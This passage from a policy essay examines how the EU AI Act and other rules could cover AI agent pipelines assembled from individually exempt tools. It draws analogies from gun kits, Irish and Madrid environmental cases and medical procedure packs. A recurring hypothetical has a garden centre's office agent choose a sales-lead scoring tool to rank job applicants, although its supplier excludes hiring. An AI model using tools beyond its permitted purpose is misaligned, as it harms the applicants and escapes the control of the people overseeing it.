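Evidence for this test is easy to collect, because an official can buy the kit, hand it to somebody and time them. It is unclear how incomplete a kit has to be before it falls outside the Act. Gorsuch likened this to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court decided only that the Act covers some kits and left harder cases for later. A seller could therefore keep removing parts until a kit no longer counts, or two sellers could each offer half. The ATF can consider how easily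 a buyer could get the missing parts, but it accepts that it cannot regulate triggers, barrels, stocks and magazines sold separately.

Software is much easier to assemble than a gun. An agent that can call other programs might connect a résumé parser in minutes, and an employee could connect a spreadsheet and an email account just as fast. If assembly within 21 minutes were the only standard, almost any set of office programs would be a hiring system. The gun test avoids this problem because the finished kit is obviously a weapon. A parser sold with a template for ranking applicants has an equally obvious purpose, but a general-purpose office agent does not.

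### Irish bogs and a Madrid ring road

Under EU environmental law, a group of projects can need an assessment because of their combined effects, whatever the developers intended. A 1985 directive requires member states to assess a project before allowing it if it is likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many types of project, each country may set thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment.

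Ireland set some of these thresholds by area alone, at 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for clearing land. The European Court of Justice described the results in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). In the Burren, a limestone area rich in plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new clearance sites covering 256 hectares in all. The sites averaged just over four hectares, and nobody had assessed any of them. Ireland had never assessed a peat project either, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry.

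Ireland already had an aggregation rule for forests, which counted any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years towards the limit. But different developers could each plant up to 70 hectares side by side and cover a whole bog without an assessment. A rule that added up one firm's modifications to an AI model but ignored the next firm's would have the same weakness.

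Ireland objected that nobody had proved any developer had abused the thresholds, and that the cleared land was less than 1% of the Burren. The judges replied that the Commission did not have to wait for damage, because the directive exists to prevent it and the flaw was in the wording of the Irish rules. They held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds for forests, land clearance and peat without preventing developers from splitting projects to get round them. Because the case was against the state, the judges did not have to decide which developer should pay for an assessment when the last of several small projects takes the total over the limit.

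The European Court of Justice's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) concerned a single developer, Madrid's city council. In January 2005 the council approved works on almost the whole of the M-30 ring road, divided into 15 projects. Regional rules required an assessment for road works longer than five kilometres. Only one of the 15 projects was that long, but the whole scheme was far longer and, by some estimates, would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The city said it wanted to reduce congestion and accidents and had never meant to avoid the directive.

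The judges' answer did not depend on whether that was true. They held that splitting projects must not defeat the directive's purpose, and told the Spanish court to consider whether the 15 projects belonged together because of their location, similarities and interactions. Under this test, an authority does not have to look for a motive, but it does have to establish how the parts affect one another.

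The case also took a long time. The European Commission announced a first warning to Spain about the M-30 in April 2006, according to *Spanje overtreedt Europese milieuregels* (2006), and the judgment came in July 2008. By then the road was almost complete, so the ruling was of little use in Madrid, as Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted.

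Disputes about where a project begins and ends are common under this test. One Irish peat scheme was below 50 hectares when it started in 1994 and above it by 1996, when somebody asked whether it needed an assessment. Sheep farming escaped the test because the Commission had not shown that it counted as a "project", although the European Court of Justice accepted that it had grown without restraint and might harm the environment. Ireland had argued that it would be absurd for a farmer to need consent to add a few sheep. It also warned that assessing very small plots would end the traditional right to cut turf for the home, because the assessment would cost more than the turf was worth. The judges answered that a country can set several thresholds, depending on the nature and location of the project, instead of a single one.

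For a hiring pipeline, the nearest equivalent is to measure the outcome for applicants who go through every stage. An authority would then judge two screening tools on their combined impact ratio, not on each tool's own. Whether programs interact would also help decide which ones belong to the pipeline. The parser interacts with the agent that ranks its records, while a payroll program in the same department does not.

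### The company that packs the surgical kit

EU medical device law makes whoever combines the parts answer for the combination. The rule is Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Suppose a company buys scalpels, clamps and syringes from three manufacturers and sells them in one box for a particular operation. Each device already has a CE marking, with which its manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements. The box is a "procedure pack", and the company must sign a statement that:

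- it checked that the devices are compatible and followed the manufacturers' instructions;
- it packaged them and passed on the manufacturers' information to users;
- it monitored, verified and validated its own work in combining them.

The company must put its name and address on the pack and keep the statement for the authorities, but the pack does not need its own CE marking. If the company includes a device without a CE marking, or combines devices in a way that does not fit their original intended purpose, the pack counts as a device in its own right. The company then takes on a manufacturer's obligations, including a formal assessment of the whole pack.

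To apply this rule, an authority only has to know who made the pack, read the statement and compare the contents with the manufacturers' instructions. It does not have to prove a motive or wait for a patient to suffer harm.

The main weakness is that the company checks its own work, and an authority sees the statement only if it asks. Published figures on how often authorities ask are hard to find. The rule can also burden small firms that make honest mistakes, since a distributor that adds one unmarked device becomes responsible for the whole pack as its manufacturer. The French industry body Snitem (2021) has published a checklist for companies in this position. Article 22 covers only packs put on the market, so it does not apply to a hospital that lays out the same instruments for its own surgeons.

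That last limit would exclude the retailer, which built its hiring pipeline for itself. Even if lawmakers extended the rule to in-house use, the retailer could rarely benefit from the lighter treatment, because software exempt from the high-risk duties has no CE marking under the AI Act. The office agent would be another obstacle, because its supplier excluded hiring and the combination therefore conflicts with its intended purpose. The AI Act has no equivalent of the lighter treatment, so a company that becomes a provider by combining ordinary tools must meet the full duties.

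### The information an authority would need

An official who knew only which four products the retailer had bought could apply the readiness test by buying copies and trying to connect them. For the other tests, the official would need records that mostly only the retailer has.

| Test | What the authority must show | Information needed about a software pipeline | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (cash reports) | The company separated the parts in order to avoid the rule | Emails, design documents and legal advice; any earlier version in which one product did the whole job | The company |
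| Readiness to assemble (gun kits) | A customer can easily turn the parts into the regulated product | Ready-made connectors and templates; the time and skill needed to connect the tools; which parts are missing | Anybody who can buy the tools |
| Combined effect (environmental assessment) | The parts belong together and jointly have a significant effect | Which tool feeds which; logs from every stage; results for all applicants, by group | The company that runs the pipeline |
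| Duty on the assembler (medical packs) | This company combined the parts, and either did not check them or used them outside their intended purpose | Who connected the tools; each supplier's instructions and exclusions; tests of the whole pipeline | The assembler, with some documents from suppliers |

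## How should an agent pipeline built from exempt parts be regulated?

The medical-pack rule works because someone has to assemble the pack, and an official can find out who did. A pipeline of AI agents may have no such person, so proposals for regulating pipelines need testing on two cases.

One is the retailer's hiring pipeline. The retailer chose and connected a résumé parser, a pattern checker, a summariser and a general office agent, and could draw a diagram of them. The agent invites 100 of 1,000 applicants to interviews.

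The other is a garden centre with 12 employees that subscribes to a general office agent. The manager has 60 applications for a job and asks the agent for the best five. The agent searches an online catalogue and picks a parser, a search service that looks up past employers, and a scoring tool whose maker sells it for ranking sales leads. It combines their results in a way that no person designed and returns five names. For the next vacancy it may pick three different tools. The supplier's documents rule out using the agent for hiring, the tool makers don't know of the garden centre, and the manager doesn't know which tools the agent used.

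### Rules built around fixed products

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act applies to most agents but fits them badly. Like earlier critics, they say the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles. They call such rules "artifact-centric" because the rules attach to a model or system whose risks can be assessed in advance. An agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has, and all of these can change after the assessment.

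Their main example is a vending machine that Anthropic's Claude model ran in the company's office in 2025. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving large discounts to employees who asked. Better models and a second agent acting as chief executive later improved the results. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An assessor who had seen the improved version only in Anthropic's offices might well have approved it.

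The critique applies more strongly to the garden centre than to the retailer. The retailer's four tools stay the same from one vacancy to the next, so somebody can test them together, and the Commission's draft rule on combined systems would treat them as one system. The main difficulty there is deciding who is responsible. At the garden centre, all three assumptions fail. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many makers of agents' tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies mainly on contracts to get their cooperation. The garden centre has no contract with any of its three toolmakers.

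In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven official and academic definitions of agents and argue that they overlook what gives an agent its autonomy: its standing instructions, its permissions to use other software, its isolation from other systems and the code that coordinates its work. They also say that the Act's division between provider and deployer collapses when a deployer puts an open model in a program that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. That goes too far, because a company that builds such a system for its own use can be its provider. But their list is useful to regulators, who can inspect permissions and code.

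### Judging a pipeline by its effect

A regulator who learns little from the parts can look at what the combination does to people. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents share the same basic design, so the rules that apply to one depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. By that approach, the retailer and the garden centre are both screening job applicants, whatever the sales tool's usual purpose.

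A rule based on effects can impose duties in advance on any combination of parts that influences a listed decision, as the Commission's draft and Colorado's new law do in different forms. Or it can prohibit a bad result, as Illinois does for discrimination, and leave the company free to decide how to avoid it.

The retailer has enough applicants for a regulator to check its results. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the agent invites 65 men and 35 women. A random choice would include 35 women or fewer about once in 1,000 attempts, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Suppose the garden centre has 30 applicants of each sex, and the agent returns four men and one woman. The women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's, which looks much worse than the retailer's result, but a random choice would include one woman or none about 18% of the time.

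A regulator could learn more about the garden centre's agent by pooling results from thousands of small employers. The agent's supplier may have the shortlists, but it probably doesn't know the applicants' sex or ethnic origin, and EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin. The regulator could instead open an account, submit invented applications that differ in one respect, and repeat the request many times. This would be practical even if the agent used different tools each time.

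An effect test is hard to avoid by redesign. If the retailer had its agent list the 100 names alphabetically, the agent would still have chosen them. A company can more easily avoid the test by keeping no record of the people it rejected, so the rule needs a duty to keep records, which is also its main burden. An effect test also doesn't establish who must prevent the harm it identifies.

### Duties for whoever runs the orchestrator

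Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, call for oversight to shift to the "orchestration layer", where one agent coordinates others. An orchestrator typically divides a task into steps, chooses an agent for each, keeps the shared memory, settles conflicts between results, checks quality and pauses for human approval. Its operator is well placed to see the whole system because only the orchestrator handles the work of every other agent.

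Hacker and Holweg consider a new legal category, the "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent), for agents that many customers build on. Whoever assembled a general-purpose model into such an agent would become its provider, with duties like those of model providers but adapted to cover the safe use of tools, the limits of the agent's autonomy and the consequences of long chains of actions. One of their examples is a "person evaluator" that customers could integrate into hiring, university admissions and medical triage.

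Their main argument for the category is efficiency, because one company would address a shared risk once instead of leaving every customer to do it. The software around a model can also create risks that the duties attached to the model don't cover. A capable agent may also run on a model too small to trigger those duties.

They nevertheless decide against the new category for now. Their main objection is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has duties. They also point to the burden on small firms, and to EU cybersecurity and product liability laws that cover some of an agent's risks. They would reconsider the idea when the Commission reviews the Act.

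These objections are less persuasive for hiring. The garden centre's applicants are at risk because the agent used a sales tool to judge people. The duties on powerful models don't address that risk because they concern large-scale dangers, and cybersecurity law doesn't address it because there was no attack.

A narrower duty could fall on whoever sets the orchestrator's permissions, which are among the mechanisms Osmond and Jego list. That would be the retailer in the hiring pipeline, because it connected the tools, and the agent's supplier in the garden centre's case, because it let the agent choose from an open catalogue. For any task on the Act's high-risk list, the agent could use only tools that the permission-setter had approved and tested together, and it would log each use. Hacker and Holweg warn that recording every step of an agent's decision-making would take a great deal of storage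 and energy, but a log of tool use would be small. Sending 60 applications to three tools would create about 180 entries.

The supplier knows how its agent selects tools but not how each tool works inside. It could still test the tools' results. A regulator could ask for the list of approved tools and the log, then run its own test applications.

Suppliers would try to make someone else the permission-setter. A supplier could ship an agent with no tools and an "allow all" button, so that the customer sets the permissions with one click. The rule would have to treat defaults and one-click choices as the supplier's own. A supplier could also separate the component that plans the work from the one that selects tools, and sell them through two companies. The retailer could replace its agent with a short script that calls the parser and the checker and sorts the results. The duty should therefore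 apply to whatever coordinates the parts, whether or not it contains AI.

### Duties for the employer

Another option is to make the deployer responsible, because it chose to use the agent and its decision affects the applicant. Article 25 of the Act already does this in part by treating a deployer as a provider if the deployer gives a system a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg would also require deployers of autonomous agents in high-risk areas to follow an oversight schedule with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope and written results. The makers of underlying models would have to cooperate with a deployer that had become a provider, because the deployer can't document how somebody else trained the model.

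The retailer could manage much of this. It knows which tools it connected and could have a recruiter read a sample of rejected applications for each vacancy. But it doesn't know how the tools work, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that making a company responsible means little unless it has the technical means to monitor or override the agent. The July 2026 amendment helps somewhat because, by their account, it requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. However, these duties don't apply to the office agent's supplier, because it excluded hiring as a use.

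The garden centre's manager couldn't review tools whose names they never see, or obtain documents from companies with which they have no contract. Suppliers can lack information too. CERRE notes that an agent may connect to a web service only once the agent is running, so the service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Signing a separate written agreement with each owner is hardly realistic. The Act's exemption for open-source components usually doesn't apply to these services, because a service can be free to use without having an open licence.

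CERRE would impose duties only on suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider for that system. Each of them would then get the information it needed from its own suppliers. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but the exclusion would not count if its marketing or other circumstances showed that it had accepted such use. CERRE's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but its point about unwitting services holds regardless. The approach works reasonably well for the hiring pipeline. In the garden centre case, it leaves the parser, the search service and the sales tool with no duties, so it protects applicants only if somebody else is responsible for the combination.

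Deployer duties also encourage what Yew and colleagues call finger-pointing. Providers can describe their products' uses narrowly, as with the essay marker, and leave the obligations to their customers. Yew and colleagues cite a parallel in data protection, where Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to tell students about their data. Deployers can respond by making only small changes, such as changing an agent's instructions instead of retraining its model, and then argue that they had not substantially modified the agent.

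### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. The legislature would decide which companies are large enough to cover, then regulate how each one manages its risks. Some American bills and laws already do this in part, using revenue or spending to decide who has the heaviest duties.

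If its duties depend on the size of the whole company, a developer has much less to gain by calling a model a system or dividing one product into four tools. Those duties would also cover unreleased models, so nobody would have to argue about whether the company had put them into service.

According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that could make such rules. Its rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer. The body would enforce them itself, and developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect either that the industry will control the body or that its rules will stifle development.

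Entity-based regulation would do little about the hiring pipeline. The parser, the checker and the summariser may come from small firms, and the retailer, however large, is not an AI developer. Such regulation could help the garden centre if a large laboratory sells the agent, because a regulator could require the laboratory to control how all its agents choose tools. If a start-up sells the agent, it would cover nobody. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same objection to the laws of California and New York, which they say may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

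Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for frontier AI, so its failure to protect job applicants is not a flaw. A regulator could check a company's accounts, safety procedures and staff, which are harder to disguise than a product description. The obvious ways to avoid the rule are to stay below the size limit or move work to a separate company. Counting affiliates' figures together, as California's revenue test does, prevents some of this avoidance but does not cover independent partners.

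### A reasoned file for every exemption

The Act's public register no longer shows a provider's reasons for claiming an exemption. A stronger rule would restore them and require written documentation from anyone who treats a *combination* of tools as exempt. The retailer would have to list its four tools, describe what passes between them and explain why together they don't influence who gets an interview. It would find that explanation hard to write. This may be the proposal's main benefit, because a company that has to explain its claim is more likely to notice that the claim is wrong.

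Yew and colleagues also suggest that technical standards could add criteria to keep each exemption close to its original aim, and that the EU might require independent third parties to assess risks, because companies now assess their own. They acknowledge that the Act gives outside assessors only a limited role at first, since few have enough experience. Independent assessment would also cost far more than filling in a form.

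The garden centre could not file anything useful, because it learns about the combination, if at all, only after the agent has returned the names. The agent's supplier could file a description of how the agent selects tools and which tasks it refuses, and an official could compare that description with the agent's behaviour. A separate filing for each combination would be out of date within days.

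Regulators would also need staff to read the files. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, most of whom do not enforce the Act, and that a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority. If an official needs two days to check a file properly, ten officials working 200 days a year can check 1,000 files a year. The authority would have to choose a sample, and companies might respond by filing standard paragraphs from a law firm. Files would help most if the authority also searched for companies that had not filed, which New York City's agency declined to do for hiring tools.

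### A general clause against circumvention

Tax laws often let an authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to defeat the law. A similar clause for AI would let an authority ignore a company's division of a product if the company divided it mainly to avoid the rules. Yew and colleagues instead recommend that lawmakers clarify the Act's scope, so that putting a person, ordinary software or a foreign office between the AI and the outcome does not remove the AI from the law. They note that recital 22 already gives preventing circumvention as the reason for covering foreign companies whose systems' output is intended for use in the EU.

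A general clause doesn't require lawmakers to predict every trick. But it has the same weakness as the intent test for cash deposits. The retailer can protect itself by recording a business reason for using four tools, such as price or better parsing, and that reason may be true.

The clause does not help with the garden centre's agent, because nobody split anything up and nobody had a motive to avoid the rules. Lawmakers could test for effect instead of purpose, but the clause would then be a vaguer version of the effect rule. That vagueness would leave honest companies unsure whether a sensible design choice might later look like avoidance. Yew and colleagues also note that loopholes sometimes lead to innovation that benefits society. Their specific clarifications carry less of this risk, and the one on ordinary software would help settle whether the retailer's rule about career gaps is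 part of an AI system.

### Liability after harm

Lawmakers could also let injured people sue instead of adding new duties. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, but people can sue under other laws, as Derek Mobley has done against Workday in the United States. Liability costs a careful company little until something goes wrong. It also gives whoever might have to pay a reason to test the combined system, without a regulator specifying how.

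Liability works poorly when victims can't see the harm. A rejected applicant rarely knows that an agent was involved, and the loss of one interview is seldom worth a lawsuit. The think tank interface identifies three further problems with agents: harms such as rights violations are hard to identify and prove, many companies share the responsibility, and agents are unpredictable, so it is difficult to show that anybody could have prevented the harm. The garden centre's case has all three. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which Hacker and Holweg cite as one remedy, covers losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it doesn't cover a missed interview.

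Existing doctrines may also fit such pipelines badly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. The maker of the sales tool could answer that its data were good for ranking sales leads. The error was using the tool on job applicants, which the agent chose to do.

Kolt (2026) compares agents with human representatives, whom the law controls partly through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. He doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He argues that liability must be combined with visibility, which needs new technical and legal infrastructure. A log would give the garden centre's applicants at least some evidence to sue on, but a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to delete the log unless it has a duty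 to keep it.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who knows enough in the hiring pipeline? | Who knows enough when the agent picks its tools? | What a regulator could check | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the effect | The retailer, if it keeps results by group | Usually nobody, since each employer has few applicants | Results; invented applications | Keep no records |
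| Duties on whoever runs the orchestrator | The retailer, with help from the agent's supplier | The agent's supplier | Approved tools, logs, test runs | Pass the permissions to the customer |
| Duties on the deployer | The retailer, for the set-up but not the tools' workings | Nobody; the employer never sees the tools | Contracts and review records | Suppliers exclude hiring; deployers make small changes |
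| Regulate large developers | Only the model's maker, if it is large enough, and it knows little about the hiring | The agent's supplier, if it is large enough | Accounts, procedures, staff | Stay small or use an independent partner |
| Reasoned file | Each supplier for its tool, the retailer for the whole | The agent's supplier, for its selection rules only | Files against sales material and logs | File standard text, or nothing |
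| Anti-circumvention clause | The retailer knows its own motive | There is no motive to know | Emails and earlier designs | Record a business reason |
| Liability | The retailer, once somebody sues | The agent's supplier, if logs survive | Little; courts rely on the parties' evidence | Delete logs |

### The case against wider coverage

Each proposal that protects more applicants also covers more companies, many of which have done nothing risky. The upper estimate for the cost of complying with the Act is €400,000, and even a tenth of that would probably exceed what the garden centre pays a part-time worker in a year. Hacker and Holweg note that many small and medium-sized firms build agents on models they buy from others, and that a new category would add to several existing layers of duties.

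The duties are also unclear. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* explains that an orchestrator and its sub-agents may be one AI system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents are sold separately or are only internal components. The number of systems determines how many conformity assessments the provider needs. The content of an assessment is uncertain too. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's accuracy requirement depends on there being a correct answer, and many tasks people give to agents have none. For example, two competent managers could disagree about which five of the 60 applicants are best.

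CERRE adds that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to sell to high-risk providers. It thinks this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI can do a lot of good. Suppliers with many customers could also receive too many requests for information, which might delay the important ones.

Ordinary software is perhaps the hardest problem. If anything an agent uses in a high-risk task takes on high-risk duties, the search service that looked up past employers needs a file, and a calendar or currency converter might need one too. CERRE warns that rules written for high-risk AI could spread this way through the market for digital services. Yew and colleagues mention other scholars' idea of renaming the law a "Software Act" and covering ordinary software openly, but they doubt that the public would support it.

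Desai and Riedl (2026) go further and question the need for new agent rules. They argue that lawmakers should not impose rules made for people on software, and that computer science can solve many of the problems that worry legal scholars. They point to the client-server design of modern software, in which one program sends a request and another can answer or refuse it. The maker of the sales tool can already make its server refuse requests. This works if the server can identify a request's purpose, but it may receive only a table of numbers and an instruction to rank them.

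Hacker and Holweg suggest that an agent making contracts carry a machine-readable statement of what it has authority to agree to, with a colour code for people. This gap might be filled if a tool carried a similar statement of its excluded uses, which the agent could check before sending any data. The check would add very little to the cost of each request. The agent would have to recognise that the manager's request was about hiring, which is easy when the files are job applications.

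Of these proposals, a duty on the agent's supplier best answers the objection about cost. If 10,000 small employers use the same agent and each spends €40,000, they spend €400 million in total. If the supplier instead spends €400,000 once, that comes to €40 per customer. Effect rules and liability also spare small employers most of the advance paperwork. Entity-based rules spare them all of it but leave most hiring uncovered. Deployer duties and individual files do worst, because even the smallest company has to understand a combination of parts it didn't choose.

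Rules about specific acts are clearer. A supplier can tell whether it keeps a log and a list of approved tools, but it can't be sure whether a court will find that its design circumvents the law. The anti-circumvention clause is therefore the option most vulnerable to this objection.

For ordinary software, CERRE's limit on suppliers' duties works well if the orchestrator's operator is responsible for the combination. The search service's provider then has no duties, and the agent's supplier has to decide whether to let the agent use the service on job applicants. Exclusions like Colorado's for calculators and spell-checkers would also help, but they should apply only to the tool's maker, so that a spreadsheet that ranks applicants still counts as part of the employer's process.

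Larger employers such as the retailer can reasonably bear duties of their own, because they chose the combination and have the results. For the garden centre, a sensible rule might require the manager only to tell applicants that an agent helped. The manager could also read all 60 applications in two hours, at two minutes each. The supplier could meet its duty by having the agent decline to rank applicants and offer to sort the applications by date instead. Some managers would then paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot, so a duty that covered only an agent's choice of tools, rather than the ranking itself, would be easy to get round.
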